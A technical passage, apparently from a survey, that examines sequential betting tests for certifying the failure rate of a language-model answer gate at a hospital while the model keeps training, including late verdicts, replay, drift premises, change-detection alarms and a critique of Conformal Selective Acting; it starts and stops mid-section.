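Her test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the gate was unsafe in every round, which is false in both records, and the failure rate over a long stream will be close to 9%. But the claim "this answer has at most a 10% chance of failing" is true given her information and false half the time given the training team's. A hospital that is accountable for what its own staff knew has good reason to define safety by the full record.

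If each version stays in use for a week, doctors may get a week of answers that fail 18% of the time. The tester can then detect the problem from her record, but only after an answer fails. Good versions never fail, so the first failure proves that the week's version is bad, and from then on the risk given her record is also 18%.

### Tests that work by forgetting

Some tests work only when the tester uses a reduced record of the data. An operator who wants an alarm for when an update changes the failure rate could test whether the verdicts are still exchangeable. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a sequence of passes and failures, no non-negative supermartingale for this test can ever rise if it uses the full record. The supermartingale must not grow on average for a coin of any fixed bias, so it must not grow on average at the next toss, whatever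 the bias of that toss. Changing the bias from toss to toss can imitate any sequence, so the supermartingale cannot grow on any sequence. The paper also gives a powerful e-process for the same problem, but it is not a supermartingale.

Vovk (2024), in *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing*, explains how conformal tests avoid the obstacle. For each observation they keep only a p-value, which measures how unusual it looks among the observations so far, and forget the rest. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the tester can bet against that. The method in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) is also valid but discards only a little of the full record.

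A conformal test can overstate the evidence when someone who still has the raw data decides when to stop. Choe and Ramdas ran one on simulated tosses of a coin with a fixed bias and stopped once five zeros came up in a row. The tosses were exchangeable, so the evidence should have averaged at most 1, but it averaged 1.39 over 10,000 simulations.

They prove that a bound on a probability carries over to a fuller record at no cost, while a bound on an average needs an adjuster. This is an increasing function A that satisfies

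∫ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1, with the integral running from 1 to infinity,

and the tester applies it to the highest evidence so far. One adjuster is √x − 1. To have 20 left after this adjustment, the original evidence must reach 441. Their default, (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)², gives up only a logarithmic factor when x is very large, but at this level it is dearer and requires about 950. With the default adjuster, the average in the coin experiment fell to 0.60.

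Choe and Ramdas also prove that any increasing function of the peak that works for every hypothesis and every e-process must be an adjuster. They leave open whether other kinds of correction would lose less evidence. The hospital has to accept this loss only if it wants to average evidence or carry it forward, not for a single certificate.

### Late verdicts

Even if the hospital waits for late verdicts and counts them in their original order, it still has to decide which record defines the risk. If a verdict takes five rounds, the operator fixes the policy for round 10 without the verdicts on rounds 6 to 9. If those four answers tend to fail together, multiplying their verdicts into the evidence one at a time can inflate it, as it did for the batch of two answers that always got the same verdict.

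Choe and Ramdas handle the same problem for weather forecasts made several days ahead by splitting the sequence into interleaved streams. With a delay of five rounds, one stream holds rounds 1, 6, 11 and so on, and the next holds rounds 2, 7, 12 and so on. Within a stream, every verdict arrives before the next bet. The hospital can certify without an adjuster as soon as any of the five streams reaches 100, the Bonferroni threshold for five tests at δ = 0.05. Certification will take longer because each stream uses only a fifth of the answers.

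If failures don't cluster and the hospital doesn't want to wait, it can count each missing verdict as a failure until the verdict arrives. With α = 5% and a bet of 0.2, ten missing verdicts on released answers cut the evidence to 12% of its value, but this loss disappears if the answers turn out to be right. The provisional evidence is never higher than the final evidence, so using it cannot cause an extra false certificate.

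Delay is harder to deal with when the thing under test affects it. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, study online experiments in which a treatment can change whether customers buy, how much they spend and when. The error in the estimate for one group jumps at the moment when a customer would buy under that group's treatment. They compare three records:

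- If the record reveals a customer's group on entry, it already determines the jump just before it happens, so the error is not a martingale.
- If the record reveals the group only when the actual purchase occurs, the jump may come first, so the record does not yet determine the error.
- If the record reveals the group exactly at the time of the jump, the error is a martingale.

No company could keep the last of these records, because nobody observes when a customer would have bought under the other treatment. The proof uses this record, but the estimate uses only observed data. Lindon and Kallus also show that the error in the difference between the two groups is not a martingale with respect to any record, so they bound each group separately and combine the bounds. A hospital that compares two versions on live questions faces a similar difficulty if one version's answers take longer to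 check.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares customer service set-ups using cheap scores from a language model and occasional human audits. It works from a record of returned outcomes because the audits come back late. It proves that the limit on wrong choices still holds, that the cost does not change, and that the decision is delayed by at most the longest audit delay. However, the set-ups being compared do not change during the process, unlike a model in training.

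### Workers that run side by side

In large training systems, several workers often generate answers with copies of the policy while a separate learner updates the weights. By the time a worker finishes an answer it began under version 12, the learner may have reached version 15.

The safe way to order the rounds is by when the system sends out their prompts. Just before sending each prompt, the system should fix the copies of the policy and scorer, the threshold and the bet for that round, so that only verdicts from earlier rounds can have influenced them. Verdicts that have not yet arrived need the same care as any late verdict.

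Numbering the rounds by completion is risky because quick answers finish first and are often answers to easy questions, so a tester who bets heavily on early finishers is betting mostly on easy questions. Scoring each answer with the newest scorer is also a mistake. By the time round 40 finishes, that scorer may have trained on the verdict from round 43, so the evidence from round 40 would contain information about a verdict the test has not yet counted. Wang and colleagues warn of this problem in asynchronous experiments generally, because the past of one stream may reveal the future of another.

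The hospital may also test several candidate versions at once and divide its error budget among them. In *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (2018), the unfinished tests form a "conflict set", and the significance level for a new test may depend only on outcomes already known. According to the review *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), levels set while other outcomes are unknown are often stricter, so running tests in parallel saves time but can lose power.

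### Updates in mid-batch

Khosravi and Huo assume one update between rounds. Their main assumption does not cover updates in the middle of a batch, and for these they refer operators to a variant that restarts the evidence at set times. A restart helps when the risk has drifted, but it does not turn a verdict that has already been used into fresh evidence.

The number of rounds in a batch depends on the order of scoring and training. If the system generates and scores all 100 answers before training on any of them, the batch counts as one round, however many gradient steps the learner then takes on it. If the learner updates after 50 verdicts and the new scorer rates the other 50 answers, the hospital must count two rounds of 50. The split should not separate answers to the same question, because many training methods sample a group of answers to each question, and the first four verdicts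 in a group of eight give a lot of information about the other four.

### Replayed answers and repeated questions

A replay buffer stores old prompts, answers and verdicts so that the learner can train on them again. This is harmless to the test, because those verdicts are already in F_{t−1}. But the test should count each verdict only once, so a stored answer should not re-enter it as a new round. With constant bets and unchanged scores, five passes over the same log raise the evidence from a single pass to the fifth power. Weak evidence of 2 becomes 32, which is enough for a certificate, with no new answers.

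Khosravi and Huo's live experiments used shuffled replays to extend 10,300 real rounds to five times that number, so about four rounds in five are repeats. This is a reasonable way to compare gates on equal terms, but it gives little evidence of how soon a gate would obtain a certificate from new answers alone.

Questions also recur naturally because doctors keep asking about the same drugs. The test allows for this as long as the operator fixes the bet before the prompt arrives, but the certificate then covers a mixture of repeated and new questions. Suppose 60% of questions are repeats that fail 1% of the time, and new questions fail 10% of the time. The overall risk is 4.6%, within the hospital's limit. If the share of repeats drops to 40%, the risk rises to 6.4% with no change to the model. Reusing a fixed pool of test tasks also produces repeats, but TRUST covers that case only by assuming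 a bound on the resulting bias.

### What the log must record

Timestamps alone cannot show that a verdict was new. Clocks on different machines can differ, and a verdict can affect the weights indirectly, for instance when an engineer looks at results and changes the learning rate. For every version of the policy and the scorer, the log should record the version it came from and every verdict that influenced the change, including those used to refit a calibration curve, filter the training data or choose settings. An auditor can then trace the history of π_t and S_t and check that V_t is not in it. This would expose the shared folder in the opening example only if the training team had listed it as a source.

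The log should also hold the threshold, the bet and the score that the gate used. Before each verdict arrives, the hospital can send the auditor a cryptographic hash of these entries, a short code that would no longer match if someone edited them later. Gao and colleagues order one round of TRUST as a chain of nested records. The chain begins with the history, adds the candidate and its test level, then adds one validation result at a time, and ends with the decision. A good log lets an outsider rebuild such a chain for every round.

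| Feature of the system | What else the log needs |
|---|---|
| Late verdicts | Arrival time of each verdict, and which ones were missing when the operator fixed each bet |
| Parallel workers | Order in which prompts went out, and the versions that each worker held |
| Updates in mid-batch | Which outputs already had scores before each gradient step, and which answers share a question |
| Replay buffer | A permanent identifier for each verdict, and whether the test has counted it |
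| Recurring prompts | A fingerprint of each prompt, with links to earlier verdicts on the same question |

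## Why evidence about past rounds does not certify the next version

Suppose the hospital runs the test correctly: the policy, the score map and the bet are predictable in the full record, and every verdict is new to the optimiser. If the evidence for a threshold passes 20, the test rejects the hypothesis that this threshold was unsafe in every round so far. But the next version will produce the next answers, and one update can make a threshold unsafe even if it has been safe for months.

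### An update after 300 good rounds

With a limit of α = 10%, a constant bet of 0.5 and a gate that releases every answer, a pass multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and a failure multiplies it by 0.55. If 2% of answers fail, the evidence typically exceeds 20 after about 84 rounds. After 300 rounds, with 6 failures, it is 1.05^294 × 0.55^6, or about 47,000.

Then an update raises the failure rate to 20%. The evidence now shrinks by about 8% per round.

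| Rounds since the update | Evidence | Failures since the update | Failures allowed at 10% | Average risk over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 840 | 10 | 5 | 4.6% |
| 97 | 19 | 19 | 10 | 6.4% |
| 134 | 1 | 27 | 13 | 7.6% |
| 240 | 0.0002 | 48 | 24 | 10.0% |

If the hospital withdraws a certificate when the evidence falls below 20, it withdraws this one 97 rounds after the update. By then about 19 answers have failed, while the budget allows about 10. If the hospital never withdraws certificates, this one stays false for as long as the bad version is in use.

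The threshold was safe for 300 rounds, so the hypothesis that it was always unsafe is false, and the test correctly rejected it. The update also satisfied predictability, because the new weights were in the record before round 301 began.

A longer good record makes the problem worse. After 3,000 rounds at a 2% failure rate, it would take about 1,300 rounds at a 20% failure rate for the evidence to fall below 20, and about 260 answers would fail in that time.

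### Safe once, or safe on average

One safe stretch is enough to refute the hypothesis "unsafe in every round". Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, call a hypothesis about every round a strong null and one about the average a weak null. In their example, one forecaster is slightly better than a second on Sundays and much worse on all other days. A powerful test will reject the strong null that the first forecaster is never better, even though the second is the better choice overall.

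The same can happen with a gate. Let α be 10%, and suppose that released answers fail 5% of the time on Sundays and 20% on other days, for an average of about 18%. The day of the week is known before the prompt arrives, so a tester may bet 0.5 on Sundays and nothing on other days. Her evidence typically reaches 20 after about 180 Sunday answers. She has then correctly shown that the gate was safe in at least one round, even though it is unsafe on the other six days of the week.

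A constant bet supports a stronger conclusion. Let m_t be the average of the increment X_t given F_{t−1}. It is negative when the gate is safe in round t. Divide the evidence E_t by the product

(1 − λm_1) × (1 − λm_2) × … × (1 − λm_t).

The result is a martingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 20 forever with probability at least 95%. Because 1 − x never exceeds exp(−x), the product is at most 1 if the m's add up to zero or more, and E_t is then no larger than the martingale. So, with probability at least 95%, the m's add up to less than zero whenever the evidence is 20 or more. When the gate releases every answer, this means the average of the risks so far is below α.

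In the table, the evidence is above 20 at both 0 and 50 rounds after the update, where the average risk is 2.0% and 4.6%. The claim about the average is true at both points, but the claim that the gate is safe now is false at 50 rounds.

### Average predictable risk

Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, build a version of Learn then Test around such an average. Their setting is a stream of forecasts in which one outcome may depend on earlier ones, so a fixed rule can be riskier at some times than at others. The operator has a finite list of candidate rules, such as thresholds or interval widths, and wants to know which of them meet a limit on risk. (Xu and Lu call these rules policies, a word that means the model elsewhere in this account.)

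Let L_n be the loss of one rule in round n, between 0 and a fixed bound B. The predictable risk of that round is

p_n = E[L_n | F_{n−1}].

Here F_{n−1} also contains the current input, the model's output and the decision, but not the outcome. The average predictable risk over N rounds is (p_1 + … + p_N)/N. It equals the ordinary risk if the rounds are independent draws from one source and the loss has the same expected value each time.

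The difference Z_n = L_n − p_n has mean zero given the past, so the Z_n are martingale differences. The observed average loss R̂ equals the average predictable risk, which the operator wants to know, plus (Z_1 + … + Z_N)/N. The losses may depend on each other in any way, because the p_n already account for that dependence.

The test follows the Hoeffding proof for a frozen pair, except that it takes one round at a time and so does not need independence. Given the past, Z_n lies in an interval of length B, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of exp(−sZ_n) by exp(s²B²/8). It follows that

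exp(−s(Z_1 + … + Z_k) − ks²B²/8)

is a supermartingale in k that starts at 1. Markov's inequality at round N and the best choice of s then give the p-value

p = exp(−2N(α − R̂)²/B²), for R̂ below α.

With B = 1, this is the same formula as before. If the hospital decided in advance to test at the 4,000th release, its 120 failures in 4,000 released answers and a limit of 5% again give 0.041. But this result now supports a claim about the average risk of those 4,000 answers.

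Xu and Lu also give a sharper test, which divides N(R̂ − α) by an estimate of the standard deviation of the summed differences and computes the p-value from the normal distribution. For pass-or-fail losses, the variance is the sum of p_n(1 − p_n). If every answer in the hospital's log had a risk of 3%, the p-value would be below one in a trillion. This test is valid only in the limit of a long stream, and only if the total variance settles into a steady pattern of growth and the estimates of the individual p_n become accurate on average.

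### What the experiments support

Xu and Lu trained a forecasting network on each of seven datasets covering energy use, traffic and temperature, then froze it. They tested seven kinds of error per dataset, with 2,000 repetitions each. Their main measure is the gap between the limit and the risk of the riskiest rule that a method certifies, so a smaller gap means a less conservative method. At δ = 10%, the variance-based test had an average gap of 0.9 percentage points and certified at least one unsafe rule in 9.0% of repetitions. The Hoeffding version had an average gap of 1.2 points and did so in only 0.01%. Learn then Test with a normal approximation for independent data had an average gap of 3.0 points, and two methods that correct for dependence did no better.

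The formulas don't support Xu and Lu's claim that most of the improvement comes from the new definition of risk. The definition changes what a small p-value means, but it doesn't enter the calculation of the Hoeffding p-value. One of the rival methods uses the sharper p-value from *Learn then Test*, which is never larger than Hoeffding's on the same losses. With the same data and the same correction for multiple tests, it should therefore certify at least as many rules. Yet for outcomes outside the forecast interval, with a limit of 10%, it stopped at rules with risks of 4.3% to 5.1%, while StreamLTT's Hoeffding version reached 9.2% on average. Some other difference between the runs must explain the gap. The error rates also depend on how the experiment modelled the true p_n, which nobody can observe in real data. The proof that the Hoeffding test is valid doesn't depend on any of these results.

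### From a frozen model to a changing one

StreamLTT assumes a frozen model and a list of rules that the operator fixes before certification. The Hoeffding proof requires only that losses are bounded and known once the round is over, and that p_n is the true average given everything that shaped the round. The policy and the scorer can therefore change after every verdict, as long as no verdict was used to produce the versions it evaluates. The operator can still correct for several thresholds.

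Other parts of the method depend more heavily on the frozen model. The sharper test relies on the variance settling, which a joint update can disturb, and the estimates of p_n may lag behind the new version. A candidate threshold of 0.3, which defines one gate throughout the stream when the scorer is frozen, defines a different gate after every update when the scorer changes, and the certified average covers the whole sequence of gates.

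If training uses only the verdicts on released answers, a threshold the hospital never used would have led to different training data and different later versions. That threshold's average predictable risk is its risk along the history that took place, but its risk could have been higher if the hospital had used it.

Xu and Lu's test also requires a preset N. Choe and Ramdas remove that restriction for the same kind of average by using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain their current targets. They assume nothing about how forecasters or outcomes change over time. Using 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, they found that from about the 10,000th game onwards, one set of betting odds had on average outperformed the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. That result covers only games already played, so it would remain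 true even if a forecaster changed methods before the next game and reversed the ranking.

### How far the charge against post-hoc tests goes

Khosravi and Huo's objection to post-hoc tests is correct when the operator uses the test to certify later rounds, but it does not apply to a claim about the logged rounds, whether the test uses bets or Hoeffding's inequality. The hospital can update its model every week, run the Hoeffding test afterwards on the original scores, and conclude that the average risk of its 4,000 released answers was at most 5%.

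This claim is of limited use to the hospital, which already knows that 3% of those answers failed and whose agreement is about that observed rate. The test shows only that the low rate was not just luck. The test is more useful to a buyer or regulator who wants to know how good the system was, and to an operator who can check only some of the answers.

A test on past verdicts can't certify the next version without a further assumption. Suppose two hospitals have the same model, the same questions and the same training up to round 300. The next update leaves the failure rate at 2% in hospital A but raises it to 20% in hospital B. Everything up to round 300 has the same probability in both hospitals, so any procedure that uses only those rounds is equally likely to certify round 301 in both. If the procedure wrongly certifies hospital B at most 5% of the time, it also certifies hospital A at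 most 5% of the time, even though certifying A would be correct. More data from those rounds or a better betting rule doesn't raise that limit.

A premise helps by ruling out hospital B. The past record can't justify ruling it out, since the two hospitals have the same record. Khosravi and Huo's method also needs such a premise, and they note that their predictability assumption does not provide it.

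### A safe threshold stays safe

The simplest premise that lets the hospital keep its certificates forever is that once a threshold becomes safe, no later update makes it unsafe. Until a threshold first becomes safe, its evidence is a supermartingale, so the chance of certifying it in that period is at most δ. Any certificate issued later is for a threshold that, by the premise, is still safe.

This approach does not reduce the number of released answers or require extra checks, but it assumes that the update in the example cannot happen. Rising accuracy does not justify that premise either, because a new scorer can triple the selective risk while overall accuracy stays at 85%, as in the earlier scorer-only example. The premise has to hold for the answers that pass this gate.

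The hospital can look for violations of the premise by counting each version's failures separately at the threshold in use. A high count can refute the premise, but a low count is evidence only about the updates made so far.

### Risk rises slowly

A weaker premise is that each update raises the risk by at most a stated amount. Suppose the hospital releases 400 answers a week at a steady rate, 3% of them fail, and no weekly update adds more than 0.25 percentage points to the risk. The next version's risk is then at most 0.25 points above last week's and 0.5 points above the previous week's, with the bound growing by 0.25 points for each earlier week. It is at most 0.75 points above the average of the last five weeks.

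To certify the next version at 5%, the hospital must therefore show that the five-week average is below 4.25%. With 60 failures in 2,000 answers and a constant bet of 0.3, the evidence at that limit is about 71, which is enough. Ten weeks would give the hospital twice as many answers, but the drift allowance would grow to 1.375 points, so the hospital would have to show an average below 3.625%. No constant bet would then bring the evidence above 11. Because older data reduce the sampling error but require a larger drift allowance, the hospital should choose the window and the bet before it sees the verdicts.

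The drawback is a stricter test. A gate with a true risk of 4.5% would meet the 5% limit but would pass at 4.25% only by luck.

A permitted rise of 0.25 points is hard to check. With 400 released answers per version, the difference between two weekly failure rates has a standard error of about 1.2 points, nearly five times the permitted rise. To reduce the standard error to half the permitted rise, the hospital would need about 37,000 checked answers from each version. An operator can instead limit the size of the weight changes, but the earlier bounds on total variation show how small those changes must be to guarantee much about the gate.

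### Certificates expire

The hospital can also cancel every certificate at set times and start again with evidence of 1. This limits how long a false certificate can last, but the hospital still needs one of the other premises within each period. With a restart every 200 rounds, the gate in the opening example would typically reach evidence of 20 after about 84 rounds. If the bad update came right after that, about 23 answers would fail in the remaining 116 rounds, though the budget allows about 12.

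If the dates coincide with the updates, each certificate rests only on answers from the version it covers. This removes the update problem but requires a long wait. At a failure rate of 3% and a limit of 5%, even the best constant bet takes about 610 answers to reach 20. A hospital that releases 400 answers a week and updates weekly would replace each version before certifying it.

Repeated certificates also need a shared error budget. If the hospital allows a 5% chance of error in every period, the chance of at least one false certificate grows over the year. One standard division gives the j-th period a share of 6δ/(π²j²), and these shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/j² over all periods is π²/6. With δ = 5%, the evidence must reach about 33 in the first period and 89,000 in the 52nd. The 52nd certificate would take around 2,300 answers.

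A clock is enough to enforce the dates, but the hospital has to monitor separately how fast the risk changes to know whether each period is short enough.

### Updates stop

If the hospital freezes the policy, the scorer and the threshold, and doctors keep asking the same kinds of questions, the risk stays constant. Only evidence gathered since the freeze then applies to the next answer, because earlier evidence came from other versions.

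The operator can check this premise, that the weights have not changed, more directly than the others by comparing a cryptographic hash of the weights with the one on file. But the hash can't detect changes in the questions, and a frozen model may do worse when a new drug or guideline arrives. The hospital also gives up any gains from further training. It can freeze the model for a limited time, but the certificate ends when training resumes.

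### Alarms and their delays

An operator who relies on any of these premises needs a way to notice when it fails. Khosravi and Huo suggest monitoring the running failure rate among released answers and the scorer's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. They treat a sustained rise of more than 20% in the Brier score as an early sign of trouble. That may give useful warning, but the Brier score covers all answers, so a failure near the threshold may barely change it. The running failure rate rises slowly after a good start, taking 240 rounds to reach 10% in the opening example.

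*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses a running average to monitor image classifiers that update themselves on unlabelled inputs. The monitor compares a lower bound on the average risk of the successive models with an upper bound on the original model's risk, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance. In the paper's experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20%. This reverses the average-risk argument by using the average to look for harm in a changing model.

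In one test, Schirmer and colleagues set the learning rate so high that the model soon assigned every image to the same class. The monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards, even though it used the model's own uncertainty in place of true labels. This substitution assumes that uncertainty separates good answers from bad ones well enough, which only labelled data can confirm. The hospital has verdicts, so it doesn't need the substitute. The collapse also came early in the stream, when there were few good earlier results to hold the average down. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection has serious consequences.

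A monitor can keep old successes from outweighing new evidence of risk by starting a new test in every round. *E-detectors* (2022) does this by running many evidence processes, each starting at a different possible time of change. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) explains that combining these processes gives statistics similar to CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, two classical alarms from quality control. The guarantee concerns the average run length, which is the mean number of rounds before a false alarm, and does not require independent data. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to detect when a deployed model exceeds its permitted risk.

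For the gate in the example, the tester now bets on failure. A bet suited to a failure rate of 20% doubles the evidence after each failure and multiplies it by 0.89 after each pass. If the alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 1,000, a gate that stays within the limit runs for at least 1,000 rounds on average before a false alarm. After the bad update, the alarm goes off in roughly 150 rounds, and about 30 answers fail in that time. This is slower than the original evidence, which fell below 20 in 97 rounds. But if the bad update came after 3,000 good rounds, the alarm would still take about 150 rounds, while the original evidence would need 1,300 to fall below 20.

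Smaller increases are much harder to catch. If the update had raised the failure rate to 12%, the bet suited to 20% would tend to lose money and seldom trigger the alarm. Even the best bet for 12% would take around 3,000 rounds to trigger it, so a hospital that updates its model every few hundred answers would replace that version long before then.

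## Conformal Selective Acting: a gate built on a predictable test

Khosravi and Huo propose Conformal Selective Acting (CSA) in place of post-hoc tests. CSA runs a betting test on every candidate threshold while the model is in use and releases answers at the most permissive threshold that has passed. The score maps and bets are predictable, so the evidence for a threshold is a supermartingale as long as that threshold is unsafe. The test does not establish whether a threshold stays safe after passing, and most of the theorem's conditions deal with that.

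### The algorithm

The operator first chooses m thresholds and an error budget δ. Khosravi and Huo use δ = 10% and 15 thresholds, spaced geometrically between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the calibrated scores. The evidence for each threshold starts at 1, and the gate releases nothing until a threshold passes.

1. The policy answers the prompt, and the scorer gives the answer a score.
2. If the score is at or below the largest certified threshold, the gate releases the answer.
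3. The verifier checks the answer, released or not.
4. For each threshold that would have released the answer, the program sets a bet λ = −μ̂/(1 − α)², where μ̂ is the average increment at that threshold in earlier rounds. It raises negative bets to zero and caps the rest at 1/(2(1 − α)). It then multiplies the evidence by 1 − λX, where X is the new increment: −α for a pass and 1 − α for a failure.
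5. If the evidence reaches 2m/δ, which is 300 here, the program certifies the threshold.
6. The answer and verdict join the training data, and the policy and scorer may change.

Implementers must choose between conflicting descriptions. The table of settings gives each threshold a budget of δ/m, which lowers the bar from 300 to 150. The main text counts a threshold as certified only while its evidence is above the bar, but the pseudocode for the deployed version makes a certificate permanent, even if the evidence later falls below the bar.

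Khosravi and Huo also include outputs from the calibration set in the test's starting evidence. They used the same set to fit the curve that calibrates the scores. If the same outputs served both purposes, the starting evidence includes verdicts already used to fit the curve.

A second version of the algorithm restarts at preset times and divides each period's share of the error budget equally among the thresholds. Khosravi and Huo recommend periods of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or 200 to 500 if training changes the policy more aggressively. They estimate that each restart leads to about 100 to 400 rounds without certificates.

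### The main theorem and its conditions

The theorem bounds the failure rate among released answers at every moment of the stream. It has four conditions:

- Nothing learned in a round affects the policy or scorer used in that round.
- A looser threshold releases everything that a stricter one does, and its failure rate is at least as high.
- Within each period, the most permissive safe threshold never falls. Khosravi and Huo call this threshold the frontier.
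- The operator declares an allowance ν for drift in each period, at least as large as the real drift on rounds with a safe threshold.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the observed failure rate after N released answers is then at most

α + ν̄ + c₁√(L/N) + c₂L/N, where L = log(1/δ) + log log(eN + e),

for all N at once. Here ν̄ is the average allowance over the released answers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that the statement leaves open. The proof gives usable values when ν is zero. With δ = 10%, the last two terms add about 18 percentage points after 100 released answers and 3 points after 4,000. For the hospital's 5% limit, the theorem therefore allows a failure rate of 23% at the first point and 8% at the second, and it holds with probability 80%.

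Any gate that ever opens needs some allowance of this kind, because the first released answer could fail, which would make the observed failure rate 100%. But the hospital's agreement applies at all times, so an early cluster of failures could breach it even if the theorem holds.

Khosravi and Huo get the second condition from a one-time isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve to the scores and verdicts. This puts the scores in the right order for the model that produced the calibration data. An update can change which answers fail, and the old curve may then rank the answers wrongly.

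The third condition is the earlier premise that a safe threshold stays safe. It makes the fourth nearly redundant, because a correctly certified threshold needs no allowance for drift while the premise holds, and the theorem no longer applies once it fails. The restarts help only if the frontier holds steady between them. In one place Khosravi and Huo allow the frontier to fall by at most one step on the grid of thresholds, but the theorem that rules out false certificates assumes it does not fall.

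### How long certification takes

The expected time to certify a threshold depends on its margin η, which is the release rate multiplied by the gap between the limit and the true risk. For a gate that releases 40% of answers at a risk of 3%, with a limit of 5%, η is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. Khosravi and Huo prove that, with a constant bet of η/2 and no drift, the expected number of rounds is at most

4(log(1/δ_q) + 1)/η²,

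where δ_q is the threshold's share of the error budget. They also prove that no sequential test can do better than a constant multiple of log(1/δ)/η² in the worst case. The two bounds grow at the same rate, and on that basis they call the method rate-optimal.

The constants are large, so the upper bound for this gate is about 419,000 questions, while the best constant bet would typically need about 2,900. A related theorem bounds the number of answers that CSA withholds but a gate with perfect knowledge of the frontier would have released. If the frontier never falls, that bound stays the same however long the stream runs, but it is about 365 million answers for this one threshold.

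The algorithm uses the bet in step 4 because the constant bet in the theorem depends on η, which nobody knows in advance. Khosravi and Huo state that the bet in step 4 achieves the same rate, but their proof covers only the constant bet. In their simulation with a limit of 30%, the bet in step 4 certified thresholds after 337 rounds on average, close to the 317 for the best of five constant bets.

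That result does not carry over to a limit of 5%. The best constant bet is the gap between limit and risk divided by α(1 − α), but step 4 divides the gap by (1 − α)². Its bet is therefore 2.3 times too small at a limit of 30% and 19 times too small at 5%. At 5%, the hospital's threshold would need about 33,000 questions instead of 2,900, or 33 weeks instead of three at 1,000 questions a week.

Even a model that never fails would need 2,062 passes for the evidence to reach 300, because with a 5% limit each pass multiplies the evidence by at most 1.0028. In the version with restarts, it would need about 2,000 passes in the first period and 2,500 in the second. A hospital that followed the recommended schedule would hardly ever release an answer. Any predictable bet within the permitted range keeps the test valid, so dividing by α(1 − α), or splitting the initial stake among several constant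 bets, would remove most of the delay without invalidating the test.

### A-RCPS and the difference between two risks

Xu and colleagues developed the closest earlier method, A-RCPS (active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets). One of their examples is a language model behind a safety classifier, where the operator keeps adjusting the score threshold for releasing a response to the user. They assume that the data are independent draws from one source and that risk falls steadily as the threshold becomes more cautious.

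A-RCPS also keeps one betting process per setting. It uses the least cautious setting for which every more cautious one has passed. It can end up with an unsafe setting only if the evidence crosses the bar at the boundary between safe and unsafe, so it only has to guard against that one crossing and needs no Bonferroni correction. CSA assumes the same ordering of thresholds, so it could also skip the correction if the frontier didn't change. If one threshold received the whole error budget that 15 now share, the bar would drop from 300 to 20, which would roughly halve the time to certify.

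A-RCPS can also reduce the amount of checking. The operator decides from the input how likely a label is to be worth obtaining, requests it with that probability, and divides the observed loss by the probability to keep the estimate unbiased. Khosravi and Huo use the same weighting when they check only some of the answers.

The main difference is that CSA's increment compares failures with released answers, while A-RCPS controls an average over all inputs. Khosravi and Huo adapted A-RCPS to language models to measure the effect of this difference. On simulated data with a limit of 10%, the marginal risk was 4.2% and the selective risk was 14.7%. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, they were 12.8% and 20.6%.

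The marginal figure for MedQA must be released failures as a share of all questions, which implies that the gate released about 62% of the answers. Khosravi and Huo describe the statistic as counting every failed answer, released or not, but that would give 31.5% whatever the gate does, because the model fails that share of the questions. The comparison confirms that limiting one risk does not limit the other, but it tests A-RCPS on a guarantee that Xu and colleagues never gave.

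### Eight benchmarks with a frozen model

The largest experiment used eight sets of questions from medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics. Khosravi and Huo set aside a fifth of each set for calibration and kept between 565 and 2,880 questions for evaluation. They tried six limits from 5% to 30% and ran each combination ten times, for 480 streams in total. Each stream goes through the same recorded answers 30 times, in shuffled order. They compared Conformal Selective Acting with three offline methods (conformal risk control, Learn then Test and ConfFact, a similar method for factual claims), a reweighting method called NEX-Conf, and five online methods or simple rules that control at most a long-run average.

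The running failure rate under CSA never exceeded the limit in any of the 480 streams. NEX-Conf exceeded it in 142, and each of the five online methods exceeded it in at least 32 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and limit. Conformal risk control never exceeded the limit but released nothing in 26 combinations.

The main comparison uses one limit per benchmark, which Khosravi and Huo describe as the lowest at which at least one offline method released any answers. However, all three offline methods released nothing at the chosen limit on HEAD-QA, a Spanish health licensing exam, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. CSA released between 29% and 72% of answers at the chosen limits, 52.7% on average. Learn then Test released more than CSA on MedNLI, a test of inference from clinical notes, with an average of 66.6% compared with 28.9%.

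Across all six limits, CSA released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations. At 5%, the hospital's limit, it released answers on only one benchmark, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Khosravi and Huo attribute these refusals to the lack of a valid threshold, but this is wrong for TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables. CSA released nothing there at a limit of 10%, yet at 15% it used a threshold with a failure rate of 8.2%, which also meets the 10% limit. Certifying that threshold at 10% would have taken about 30,000 rounds with the bet in step 4, but the stream had only 16,950. The best constant bet would have taken about 6,000.

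The GSM8K result depends on repeating the 1,055 evaluation questions. CSA needs at least 2,062 passes to certify anything at a 5% limit, or 1,812 with the lower bar of 150, so it would have released nothing if it had gone through the set only once, even if every answer had been right. The repetition also gives CSA an advantage over the offline methods, which used each calibration verdict once, in sets of roughly 140 to 720 questions. CSA received the verdict on every evaluation question up to 30 times.

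### Five models in training

The live experiments, with a LoRA update after every 100 questions, most closely resemble the hospital case. Khosravi and Huo ran five settings and replicated each 20 times using the shuffled replays described earlier. The table gives the share of answers released, with the reported failure rate among them in brackets.

| Questions and model | New answers | Limit | CSA | Learn then Test | Conformal risk control |
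|---|---|---|---|---|---|
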